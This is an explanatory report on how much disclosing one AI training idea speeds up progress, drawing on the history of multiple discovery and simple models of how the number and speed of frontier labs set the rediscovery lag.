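# How much does one disclosed AI idea speed up progress when only a few labs are searching?

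## What does it mean for an AI idea to arrive early?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) draws on computing power, data and ideas about how to use them. Unlike the other two, ideas can be shared almost for free. Once a researcher publishes a better way to train a model, every company with the right equipment can use it without having to rediscover it. How much the publication speeds up the field depends on how long others would have taken to find the idea themselves, which no one observes directly. The disclosure's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

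Suppose a researcher finds a training trick in January, a way of ordering the data that lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power. She publishes it that week, and the large AI companies start using it. If she had stayed silent, the companies would have kept training the old way until June, when a team at one of their labs would have found the same ordering and published it. Everyone has the trick from June on either way, so her counterfactual impact is five extra months of using it.

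Slow adoption makes little difference to the gap. If every lab needs a month of engineering before it can use the trick, the dates become February and July, still five months apart. Knock-on effects matter more. If a second idea builds on the first and the labs can start on it at once, it also arrives earlier, by up to five months, and a third idea that builds on the second may too. But if the second idea has to wait for a new chip due in August, it arrives in August in both timelines.

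The case also assumes that the June team publishes. If that team's lab kept the trick to itself, the researcher's silence would delay the trick by five months for that lab and by longer for its rivals, who would have to find it themselves or hear of it.

### Who else was close?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that any discovery moves the arrival of information to an earlier date, and that its value is the value of having the information sooner. A proof can show enormous skill and still do little for the world if somebody else was about to find it. Bostrom provoked mathematicians by applying this argument to the Fields Medal, the highest honour in their subject. Haggstrom (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and defends it to fellow mathematicians.

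A discoverer changes very little if another group would have made the same discovery within weeks, but may change a great deal if nobody else was close. Bostrom grants that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable when people use it at once, or when it supports further work that is itself important and urgent. A training trick plausibly meets the first condition, because a lab can apply it in its next training run. That makes each month gained more valuable, but doesn't increase the number of months gained.

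Haggstrom also found a puzzle in this way of counting. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different one. Suppose that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that if neither team had succeeded, a proof would have taken another ten years. If only one paper were missing, the world would lose nothing because it would still have the other. Each paper is therefore worthless by Bostrom's measure, even though together they brought the proof forward by ten years.

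The blog post *The Function of Prizes* accepts that each of two simultaneous discoveries adds close to nothing to progress, and concludes that a prize meant to encourage discovery should reward neither discoverer. But both teams can read the prize rules, and if each decides not to search because it expects the other to, the ten years are lost. The puzzle mixes two comparisons, one in which a single team drops out and one in which both do. The effects of losing each team alone need not add up to the effect of losing both.

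A single disclosure and a policy on disclosure differ in the same way. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps those who defend against them. Their answer depends partly on what they call counterfactual possession, the chance that a would-be attacker gets the knowledge even if the researcher does not publish. The attacker may discover it, get it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe count the first two routes as good reasons to think that a publication does less harm, but they would leave the third out of the decision. They say a researcher who thinks "someone will publish this soon anyway" should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

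The different treatment makes sense. Whether an attacker can work something out alone does not depend on the field's publishing habits, but whether the other group publishes does, and if every group excuses itself because the next one would publish anyway, all of them publish. This is an objection to using counterfactual impact as an excuse. It does not change how that impact is measured, which is still by the difference one disclosure made, given how everyone else was going to behave.

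### Ideas, disclosures and second discoveries

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, for instance in performance, efficiency or ease of deployment. "Idea" will do as the short form. The authors sort these ideas by the stage at which they apply:

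- Some improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, belongs here, and so do methods for cleaning data at scale. The invented trick would too.
- Others improve a model after that training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers.
- A last group makes a finished model cheaper or better in use. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save on hardware, and chain of thought has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

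The definition covers the concept and the practical knowledge needed to make it work, but not trained models, raw data or anything the field already knows.

Disclosure means making an idea available to people outside the group that found it, whether deliberately, as in a published paper, or by accident, as in a careless remark. An idea as valuable as the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets the model weigh each word against the others, can fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND study's expert workshop thought such an idea could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

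The rediscovery lag is the time between an idea's first discovery and when someone else would have found it without being told. In the invented case, it is five months. The head start is the progress the field gains from having the idea during the lag, so it depends on what people did with the idea as well as on the length of the lag.

The lag is also only an upper limit on how long having the idea early helps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an idea's "shelf life" depends on how soon somebody else finds it and how soon something better replaces it. If a superior way of ordering data appears in April, the January trick stops helping then, even if nobody else would have found it until June. They expect some ideas to give an advantage for weeks and others for years, but their analysis is qualitative and does not give figures for particular ideas.

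Historians of science call a discovery made independently by two or more groups a multiple, and one with only one known discoverer a singleton. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that singletons are the unusual cases that need explaining, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This is a real example of the silent timeline, and researchers have long tried to count how often such cases occur.

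The word "known" matters in the definition of a singleton because prompt publication removes the evidence that others were close. If the researcher publishes in January, the June team reads her paper and turns to something else. A historian then finds one discoverer and records a singleton, although a second discovery was five months away. A recorded singleton may be an idea that nobody else would have had for decades, or one that the next lab was about to find.

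### Copying something that is known to work

The time rivals take to match a new result can underestimate the lag, because news of the result tells them what is possible. In a third timeline of the invented case, the researcher's employer announces in January that it has trained a strong model on far less computing power than usual, but does not explain how. Rival labs now know that a large saving is possible, so they put people on the problem, and one of them works out the trick in March. That took two months, but the rediscovery lag is still five months, because without the announcement no rival would have had the trick before June.

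In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the atomic bomb to explain the difference. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer approaches it with a different attitude and is already "some fifty per cent of his way" there. Wiener thought the only secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built. Once that was public, he expected capable scientists anywhere in the world to build one within a few years, and he called their achievement "quasi-independent". His fifty per cent is a figure of speech and shouldn't be used in a calculation, but the mechanism behind it is sound. A team looking for an unknown improvement has to divide its effort among many possibilities, most of which lead nowhere, and decide when to give up. After an announcement, the team knows that one of them works and often roughly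 where to look, and its manager has grounds to keep funding the search.

AI had a small example in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, at first held back the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that holding back was futile. The students showed that people could repeat a known result without much trouble, but their replication is no evidence either way on whether anyone would have built such a model at that time without OpenAI's example.

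Copying an idea that has been shown to work is easier than discovering it independently, so quick copying is weak evidence that the idea was about to turn up elsewhere. Products make it hard to tell copying from independent discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can easily spot some ideas from a system's behaviour, and they give as an example the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Releasing a product partly discloses ideas of this kind, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

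### Fewer labs, faster labs

This report counts a group or lab as an independent searcher if its choice of what to try does not depend on other groups' or labs' unpublished results. Two teams that read the same internal memos count as one searcher, even if they are in different countries.

Secrecy can make several groups search separately for a result they could have shared. Wiener recalled that during the Second World War, an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, it took the equivalent of three separate discoveries for all of them to get the result. He estimated that this caused a delay of six months to a year, and probably a good deal more, and also used up extra skilled labour. He thought that with very little consultation he would have learned that one of the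 other projects was going to need the equation. Wiener disliked secrecy and was relying on memory, but the episode resembles the invented case, with the war projects in the position of labs that never saw the January paper.

The searchers that matter most for large-scale training ideas are the frontier labs, the companies with enough computing power and staff to train the most capable AI models. A small group might guess the same trick but be unable to test it at full scale. Finding an idea and using it still take different abilities, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication most helps actors who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A frontier lab that would have found the trick in June gains five months from the researcher's paper, while a weaker company that can run the method but would never have invented it may gain much more.

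Now suppose there are fewer frontier labs. June was when the fastest of the other labs would have found the trick. If some of them drop out, the fastest one left finds it in June or later. If the June lab is among those that drop out, the next might not find it until November. Fewer labs means fewer separate chances to find the idea soon, so the rediscovery lag grows on average, and one researcher's disclosure saves more time.

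Automated researchers, by contrast, could shorten the lag. These AI systems propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help, and a lab with many of them may get through its list of candidate ideas much faster than a human team could. The lab that would have found the trick in June might then find it in February, one month after the January paper. How much the lag shrinks depends on whether the systems search widely or all try the same things first, and on how much of the work is waiting for experiments to finish, which adding researchers can't speed up.

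But a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller head start. Labs that find ideas faster may also use them faster, and automated researchers building on the trick could make as much progress in one month as human researchers used to make in five.

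## How often is the same discovery made twice, and how far apart?

Researchers first studied repeated discovery by collecting examples. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published about 150 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same discovery or invention. Well-known examples of repeated discovery include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at nearly the same time.

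Larger collections followed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reported that he and Elinor Barber were closely examining 264 cases chosen from a much larger number. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later gathered 1,434 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, call this the largest collection to date and say it took a decade of searching by hand.

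Of the multiple discoveries on Merton's list, 92% of those made before 1700 led to a strenuous fight over who had been first. The share was 72% in the 18th century and 74% in the early 19th, then fell to 59% in the later 19th century and 33% in the first half of the 20th. Merton thought scientists might have come to expect others to make the same discovery, because many more people now worked in each field. The decline is consistent with multiple discoveries becoming more common, but it would also occur if scientists had become more polite.

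None of these collections gives the share of discoveries that are multiples, because the collectors did not count discoveries made only once. In his research review *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy objects that such lists prove only that two people can have the same idea. To find that share, researchers need either a model that fills in the missing cases or a field that records all finished work.

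### Filling in the missing cases

The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many independent chances to happen. Suppose that many people could make each possible discovery, that each of them has only a small chance, and that one person's success does not change anyone else's chance. Let m be the average number of people who make each discovery. The share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make is then

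P(k) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

If there are 1,000 possible discoveries and m is 1, nobody makes 368 of them, one person makes each of another 368, two people make each of 184, and three or more make each of the remaining 80. Of the 632 discoveries that people make, 368 (58%) are singletons.

In this imaginary world, most of the discoveries that are made have a single discoverer, even though none needs a particular genius. A history in which most discoveries were made only once is therefore compatible with Merton's view that any discovery could have been made independently by several people. But the same arithmetic leaves 37% of possible discoveries unmade, so a history with many independent repeats does not prove that discoveries are inevitable.

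The singleton share, m / (e^m − 1), falls from 95% when m is 0.1 to 16% when m is 3. Researchers can't count the discoveries that were never made, so they have to estimate m from the relative numbers of double, triple and larger multiples. Two models can fit those numbers equally well but give different estimates of how many discoveries are never made. Simonton (1986), in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*, analysed an alternative to the Poisson model proposed by Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, who had studied the historical distribution of multiples.

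The least believable assumption in the simple version is that every discovery has the same m, since some problems attract hundreds of researchers and others attract one. If 900 of the 1,000 discoveries have an m of 0.5 and the other 100 have an m of 5.5, the average is still 1, but about 64 discoveries are each made by five or more people, compared with about 4 when every m is 1. The number of discoveries that nobody makes also rises, from 368 to about 546.

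### A long tail in the citation records

Li and colleagues found a long tail in real data. To avoid searching by hand, they used the disruption index, a score for how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. Let N_i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite the references but not the paper. The score is

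D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 120 cite only the references, D is 40/200, or 0.2.

Li and colleagues argue that a high D score mainly means that a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They treat papers that displace the same reference as multiples. They grouped 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, each with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, by most-cited reference. More of the groups were large than a Poisson distribution would produce. Merton's list, Simonton's list and 880 cases from a database of protein structures had the same long-tailed shape, so the index alone probably did not create it.

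The papers in a group may not be independent discoveries. Two papers can displace the same reference decades apart, and the later authors may have read the earlier paper. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a good multiple, because Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 reworked Gödel's incompleteness theorems by different routes. Their other example is the structure of DNA, where papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, both from 1953, displaced an incorrect three-stranded model. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model, so the teams did not search independently. Li and colleagues head their main figure "Multiple Discoveries are not independent", although they describe Franklin and Gosling's proposal as independent.

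Their evidence that papers in a group address the same problem is weak too. They sorted papers into 292 fields, such as molecular biology, and found that a highly disruptive paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for fields drawn at random. Almost any paper would be more likely than chance to share a field with its most-cited reference, because researchers mostly cite work from their own field. Two molecular biology papers that build on the same predecessor can still address different problems.

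The index can also hide real multiples. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) consider two simultaneous papers that together make all earlier work obsolete, so that later authors cite both and nothing older. If one of the two cites the other, the citing paper's score can drop from 1 to −1, because the other paper now counts as earlier work that later authors still cite. Kim and colleagues built an alternative score that uses the whole citation network to measure how far a paper's successors have moved away from its predecessors. The ten papers on which the old and new scores differed most all belonged to breakthroughs that appeared in more than one paper, either because separate teams reached the same conclusion or because the same authors split a result in two, which is not a multiple in Merton's sense.

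Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but a long tail is weak evidence for that. Unequal interest in different problems is enough to produce a long tail, as in the example with two values of m, where the longer tail came with more discoveries that nobody made. Researchers building on each other's work would also produce one. The 12,564 papers all report discoveries that somebody made, so they can't show how many were missed. Merton was more careful, writing in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that these were still poorly understood because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

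### Races to solve a protein

Duplicate discoveries can be counted more completely in structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and customarily deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which typically keeps it confidential until publication. If two teams finish the same structure at about the same time, the archive has a dated record of what each had completed before the other's work became public.

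The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to find races between 1999 and 2017. Clancy reports that they found more than one independent discoverer for 2.9% of proteins, even though they also counted teams working on closely related proteins.

That is far below the 42% of discoveries that are multiples in the Poisson model when m is 1. Fitting the model to 2.9% gives an m of about 0.06, which would mean that researchers never solve 94% of the structures they could solve. But the model assumes that people keep working regardless of what others publish. A team that is far behind has good reason to stop once another team publishes the answer, so the 2.9% includes only the rivals who were close enough to finish.

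Hill and Stein also found that interest in proteins was very uneven. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts researchers could have known before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predictions drew more teams. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers.

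Multiples are therefore more common where researchers know in advance that an answer would matter. Every AI company knows that cheaper training would matter, so the average protein may be a poor guide to ideas for making training cheaper. However, nobody knows in advance which trick will work.

Clancy sets the protein figure beside several other attempts at a count:

| Field | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
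|---|---|---|
| Scientists surveyed in 1966 | Somebody else publishes the result first | about 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams complete closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same lasting technical term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office decides a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% of applications |

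Clancy based the survey figure on the 1.2% of responding scientists who said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. He roughly doubled this, assuming that the average project was half finished. In the same survey, 63% had been beaten to a project at least once in their careers, which is consistent with the low rate per project because a career contains many projects. He considers the 5.6% too high because it includes authors who used a new term in two of their own papers. The patent figure is probably much too low because it covers only inventors who filed and then fought the dispute to a decision.

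### Hidden multiples and doubtful ones

All these counts miss rivals who, like the June team in the training-trick example, gave up once they read about the result. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' concern with being first as evidence that such rivals are common. But worried scientists may overestimate how close their rivals are.

A change in American patent practice allows a more direct test of whether disclosure prevents duplication. Since 2000 the patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it grants the patent, which can take years. Lück and colleagues, in a study that Clancy describes, compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with a pending one by 5 to 15%. Patents are hard to search, however, and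 many inventors may never have looked, so researchers who read each other's papers every week would probably respond more strongly to disclosure.

Loose definitions, by contrast, inflate the count. In the encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) requires only that people independently express "a similar theory, form, model, or invention", and "similar" can cover a great deal. Kim and colleagues list the conservation of energy among simultaneous discoveries, but the historian Thomas Kuhn denied that it was one, because the experimental and conceptual pieces emerged at about the same time and the theory took shape from them soon afterwards.

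Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Kuhn's objection and proposes looking at individual theorems, which have more definite boundaries. Deciding whether two people proved the same theorem can still take judgement. In 1954, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the greatest possible flow through a network, and in 1956 Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version, which a strict count would exclude.

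Even discoverers find it hard to establish that they worked independently, because people forget what they have read. The statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author introduced a system for numbering the tables in their textbook by the page on which each appears. An economist later told Wallis that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis was almost certain that the handbook was in his office, among books a predecessor had left him. He didn't recall opening it, but thought it quite possible that he had seen the system there, forgotten it, and later reinvented it. Merton calls this cryptomnesia and gives many other examples, including Sigmund Freud, who suspected it in himself.

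The lists also overrepresent repeats of famous discoveries, because a collector is more likely to hear about them. But important problems attract more researchers, as the protein races show, so some of the difference in how often famous and obscure discoveries are repeated is real. The lists are probably very misleading about ordinary discoveries and less so about important ones.

### How long the second discovery takes

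The gap between discoveries can be anything from a few days to more than a thousand years. Whitty's survey of mathematics includes these cases:

| Result | First discovery | Later discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli numbers | Takakazu Seki, published 1712 | Jacob Bernoulli, published 1713 | 1 year |
| Clausen–von Staudt theorem | Thomas Clausen and Karl von Staudt, 1840 | Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1911 | 71 years |
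| O'Nan–Scott theorem | Camille Jordan, 1870 (most of it) | Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott, 1979 | 109 years |
| Semiregular tilings of the plane | Johannes Kepler, 1619 | Paul Robin, 1887 | 268 years |
| Pappus–Guldin theorems | Pappus, around 300 | Paul Guldin, early 17th century | about 1,300 years |

Whitty chose interesting cases, so they show the range of gaps but not how common each length is. Clancy extrapolates from the yearly rates to estimate a typical gap. If a researcher drops a project and the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, a rate he tries out for important papers, it is 12%. A second discovery becomes more likely than not after about 27 years at 2.5% a year, and after less than seven years at 10%.

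Patent records suggest an even slower rate of rediscovery. Clancy estimates that, over a later decade, at most 8% of patented inventions are the subject of another application that is rejected because the idea is already taken. This figure may include applicants who copied the invention, and it omits inventors who searched the records and gave up.

His extrapolation assumes a constant chance per year, which is hard to reconcile with the case of Gregor Mendel. Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866, and in 1900 the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported similar results. So few people had read Mendel's paper that it discouraged almost nobody from doing the same work, so the 34 years are closer to a true rediscovery lag than most recorded gaps. But three rediscoveries in one year, after decades with none, suggest that the chance of finding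 the idea had risen sharply by then, probably because biologists had learned more about heredity and begun to ask different questions.

In *The Reification of Mendel*, Brannigan questions whether this was the same discovery. On his reading, Mendel was studying how crossing plants might produce new species, and biologists who were arguing about variation within species later reinterpreted his experiments to suit their own work. If so, the 34 years separate two different ideas. Either way, Mendel's paper had little effect while hardly anyone read it. Merton used such neglect to argue that a second discoverer is not superfluous, because a published idea can go unnoticed until somebody finds it again.

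The O'Nan–Scott theorem, a result in the mathematics of symmetry, has a similar history. Jordan had most of it in 1870, but other mathematicians overlooked it until O'Nan and Scott independently proved the theorem in 1979. The mathematician Peter Cameron explains, and Whitty repeats, that the theorem had little use until mathematicians could combine it with the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. This suggests that the theorem's usefulness changed more than its difficulty over those 109 years.

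Wars and political barriers have also kept discoveries from people who might have repeated them. Clancy reviews a study in which Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War. Scientists cited far less enemy work once the war began, and the two sides' topics became less similar every year until the war ended. Scientists on the two sides moved on to different problems more than they repeated each other's discoveries.

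The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas that received much less attention in the United States. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Stories like this show that a large community of capable people can miss an idea for decades, but they don't show how often that happens. Clancy also points out that the numbers of papers and citations in mathematics changed little after the separation ended. The most important results may have reached the other side earlier, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

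Heike Kamerlingh Onnes first liquefied helium at Leiden in 1908, and nobody else managed it until a Toronto group did so in 1923. Replication is normally quick once a result has been demonstrated, but other physicists lacked an elaborate cooling plant and enough helium, which was scarce. They also had less reason to build a plant once Onnes had won the race. The 15-year gap is therefore a poor measure of how soon someone else would have liquefied helium if Onnes had failed. It does suggest that knowing about a result is of little use to a group without the equipment to reproduce it.

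## How do the number and speed of searchers set an idea's head start?

Most recorded gaps between a first and second discovery of the same idea come from fields that had more searchers and slower tools than frontier AI research has today. A simple model shows how the gap changes with fewer, faster searchers. Its numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for AI.

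### The expected wait

Suppose somebody has just found an idea, and n independent searchers do not have it. Each has a discovery rate h, the chance per year that a group working at human speed finds the idea. If automated researchers let a lab get through ideas s times as fast, its rate rises to s × h. The rates of independent searchers add up, so the expected rediscovery lag in years is

L = 1 / (n s h)

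With an h of 0.02, or 2% a year, the formula gives these lags:

| Searchers without the idea | Search speed | Combined rate per year | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human groups | 1 | 4 | 3 months |
| 5 labs | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 5 labs | 40 | 4 | 3 months |
| 4 labs | 40 | 3.2 | 3.75 months |
| 4 labs | 50 | 4 | 3 months |

Five labs match 200 human groups when each lab searches 40 times as fast as a human group, because 200 divided by 5 is 40. This break-even speed doesn't depend on h. If the idea were ten times harder to find, both the 200 groups and the five fast labs would take two and a half years.

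The rows with four labs cover the case in which the discloser is one of the five labs. It can't rediscover its own idea, so only four labs remain and the break-even speed rises to 50. Losing one searcher lengthens the lag by 25% in a field of five labs, but by only half a percent in a field of 200 groups.

If the labs differ, an idea's head start also depends on which lab discloses it. Suppose one lab has a rate of 0.06 and the other four have 0.01 each, for the same total of 0.1. An idea from an outsider still has an expected lag of ten years. An idea from the strongest lab has an expected lag of 25 years at human speed, because only the four weaker labs, with a combined rate of 0.04, are left to find it.

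Individual cases vary widely around these averages. Five labs at human speed have a 9.5% chance of finding the idea within a year and a 37% chance of still not having it after ten. Clancy tried the same combined rate, 10% a year, for important scientific papers. The 200 groups have a combined rate 40 times as high, so their average lag of three months is very short compared with the historical evidence.

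The model's components come from economics. In 1961 Richard Nelson asked when a manager should pay several teams to develop rival designs in parallel if the manager can't tell which one will work. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, each firm's research spending gives it a constant chance per unit of time of making an invention, and the first firm to succeed wins the patent.

Loury also found that each firm spends less on research as the number of rivals grows. If AI labs behave the same way, each of five labs searches harder than each of 200 groups would, so h rises as n falls. With an h of 0.1 instead of 0.02, five labs at human speed would need two years instead of ten to find the idea, and their break-even speed would drop from 40 to 8. But the effect may be weaker in AI, because Loury's firms compete for a single prize, whereas a lab that finds a training idea second can still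 use it.

The formula also treats a lab working at 40 times human speed as equal to 40 separate groups, which leaves out time spent waiting for experiments and overlap in the work of its automated researchers.

### When nobody knows how hard the idea is

The discovery rate of a particular idea is never known in advance. One way to allow for this is to give h a range of possible values. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice because it covers only positive numbers and keeps the algebra short. It has a shape a and a rate b, and its average is a/b. Averaging over all the values of h, the chance that n searchers at human speed have not found the idea by time t is

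P(t) = (b / (b + nt))^a

and the expected remaining wait at that time, for a above 1, is

W(t) = (b + nt) / (n(a − 1))

For faster labs, nst replaces nt in both formulas, and the wait is also divided by s.

Let a be 2, b be 50 and n be 5. The expected wait at the start is 50/5, or ten years. If nobody has found the idea after five years, the expected remaining wait rises to 75/5, or 15 years, because h is uncertain and the labs' failure is evidence that the idea is hard. If h were known, the labs would learn nothing from their failure, and the expected wait would still be ten years.

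The average h in this example is 0.04, twice the value in the first model, yet both give an expected wait of ten years. Hard ideas cause the difference. Five labs need 20 years on average for an idea with an h of 0.01 and just under three years for one with an h of 0.07. The average of those two waits is more than 11 years, although five labs would need only five years for an idea with the average h. Uncertainty about difficulty therefore produces more quick rediscoveries and also more very slow ones:

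| Years of search by five labs | Chance nobody has found it, h known to be 0.02 | Chance nobody has found it, h uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 5 | 61% | 44% |
| 10 | 37% | 25% |
| 20 | 14% | 11% |
| 40 | 2% | 4% |

In the uncertain case, half of such ideas are rediscovered within about four years, although the average wait is ten years. If a is 1 or less, the range includes so many nearly impossible ideas that the average wait is infinite, and the median is the only useful summary.

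The amount of searching it takes to find an idea, not the number of years, shows how hard the idea is. Two hundred human groups do as much searching in six and a half weeks as five labs at human speed do in five years. So if a handful of slow labs haven't reported an idea, that is weak evidence that it is hard.

The first discovery is also evidence about h. Suppose one of the five labs finds the idea at the end of the five empty years. Based only on the years without a discovery, the other four labs' expected wait would be 75/4, or almost 19 years. But a lab much like them has just succeeded, which makes a high h more likely. This success raises a from 2 to 3 in the formula, and the expected wait falls to about nine years.

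Both versions of the model assume that the idea could have been found at any time, but discovery rates can jump, as they seem to have done before the rediscoveries of Mendel's work. Training models to reason is a plausible example in AI. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho for the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that such training would have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2 but became very important for much larger models. Years in which no lab could have made such an idea work are no evidence of how hard it is. Once the labs have enough computing power, they can all find it at about the same time.

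### How much progress fits into the lag

A fast field advances further in a month than a slow one, so months are a poor measure of how far AI would have advanced before someone else found the idea.

To measure the lag in progress, suppose that M other ideas are open to discovery at any time, that each is worth an amount g, and that a new one opens up whenever somebody finds one. Searchers find each open idea at a rate of n × s × h. If they share all their findings, the field advances by M × n × s × h × g a year. Over an expected lag of 1/(n s h) years, its progress is

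M n s h g × 1/(n s h) = M g

Neither the number of searchers nor their speed changes the average number of other ideas found before an idea's second discovery. Faster search brings that discovery sooner, but it brings every other discovery sooner by the same factor.

Labs may also keep their findings secret. Each lab then advances only through its own discoveries, at M × s × h × g a year, and its progress before the first rediscovery anywhere is M g / n. Speed cancels again, but the number of searchers does not. With 30 open ideas the figures are:

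| Searchers | Expected lag | Ideas the field finds during the lag, if all share | Ideas each searcher finds during the lag, if all keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human groups | 3 months | 30 | 0.15 |
| 5 labs at human speed | 10 years | 30 | 6 |
| 5 labs at 40 times human speed | 3 months | 30 | 6 |

When labs keep their ideas secret, each lab has to find the idea itself, so disclosure is more valuable than the last column indicates. Finding the idea takes a lab 50 years on average at human speed and 15 months at 40 times human speed. Either way, the lab finds 30 other ideas first.

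When everyone shares and the discloser is one of the five labs, the cancellation is only approximate. All five labs keep finding other ideas, but only four can rediscover this one, so the field finds 37.5 other ideas before one of them does, instead of 30. With 200 groups, the same correction adds less than one idea.

Real labs fall somewhere between sharing and secrecy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that the whole industry adopted from those that belong to particular developers. The shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient, while one developer could need up to 61 times as much computing power as another to reach the same capability. The paper concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Some of the 61-fold difference probably comes from luck and specialisation, since models from the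 same developer also vary a good deal, but the case in which labs keep ideas secret is still plausible.

### Which assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that ideas are equal, that their supply is constant and that searchers work independently. The first assumption is wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the sources of efficiency gains in language-model training between 2012 and 2023. An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the computing power needed for a given performance. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and found that most changes gave a gain of less than two.

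They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A second idea, the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, changed how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, and added a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements in the reconstruction, none of which depended on scale, added a factor of 2.6.

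Because gains multiply, calculating each idea's share of the total requires logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains and the rebalancing for 16%, so these two ideas together account for 88%.

The exact shares are uncertain. Ho points out that the experiments used about 100,000 times less computing power than the models to which the trend was extended. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, found almost no sign that gains grow with scale. However, that study fitted statistical models to results from many developers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared designs under controlled conditions, which better isolates the effect of one idea. They also found that the sizes of the gains were very uneven among ideas whose gains did not depend on scale.

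When some ideas matter much more than others, progress during any one lag is hard to predict. If one of the 30 open ideas is as important as the transformer and no harder to find than the rest, labs have an even chance of finding it before they rediscover the disclosed idea, and the total progress depends mostly on whether they do. The number and speed of labs still cancel out when ideas differ in importance or difficulty. If the disclosed idea is ten times harder to find than the others, the field finds 300 other ideas before it instead of 30, regardless of how many labs are searching or how fast they work.

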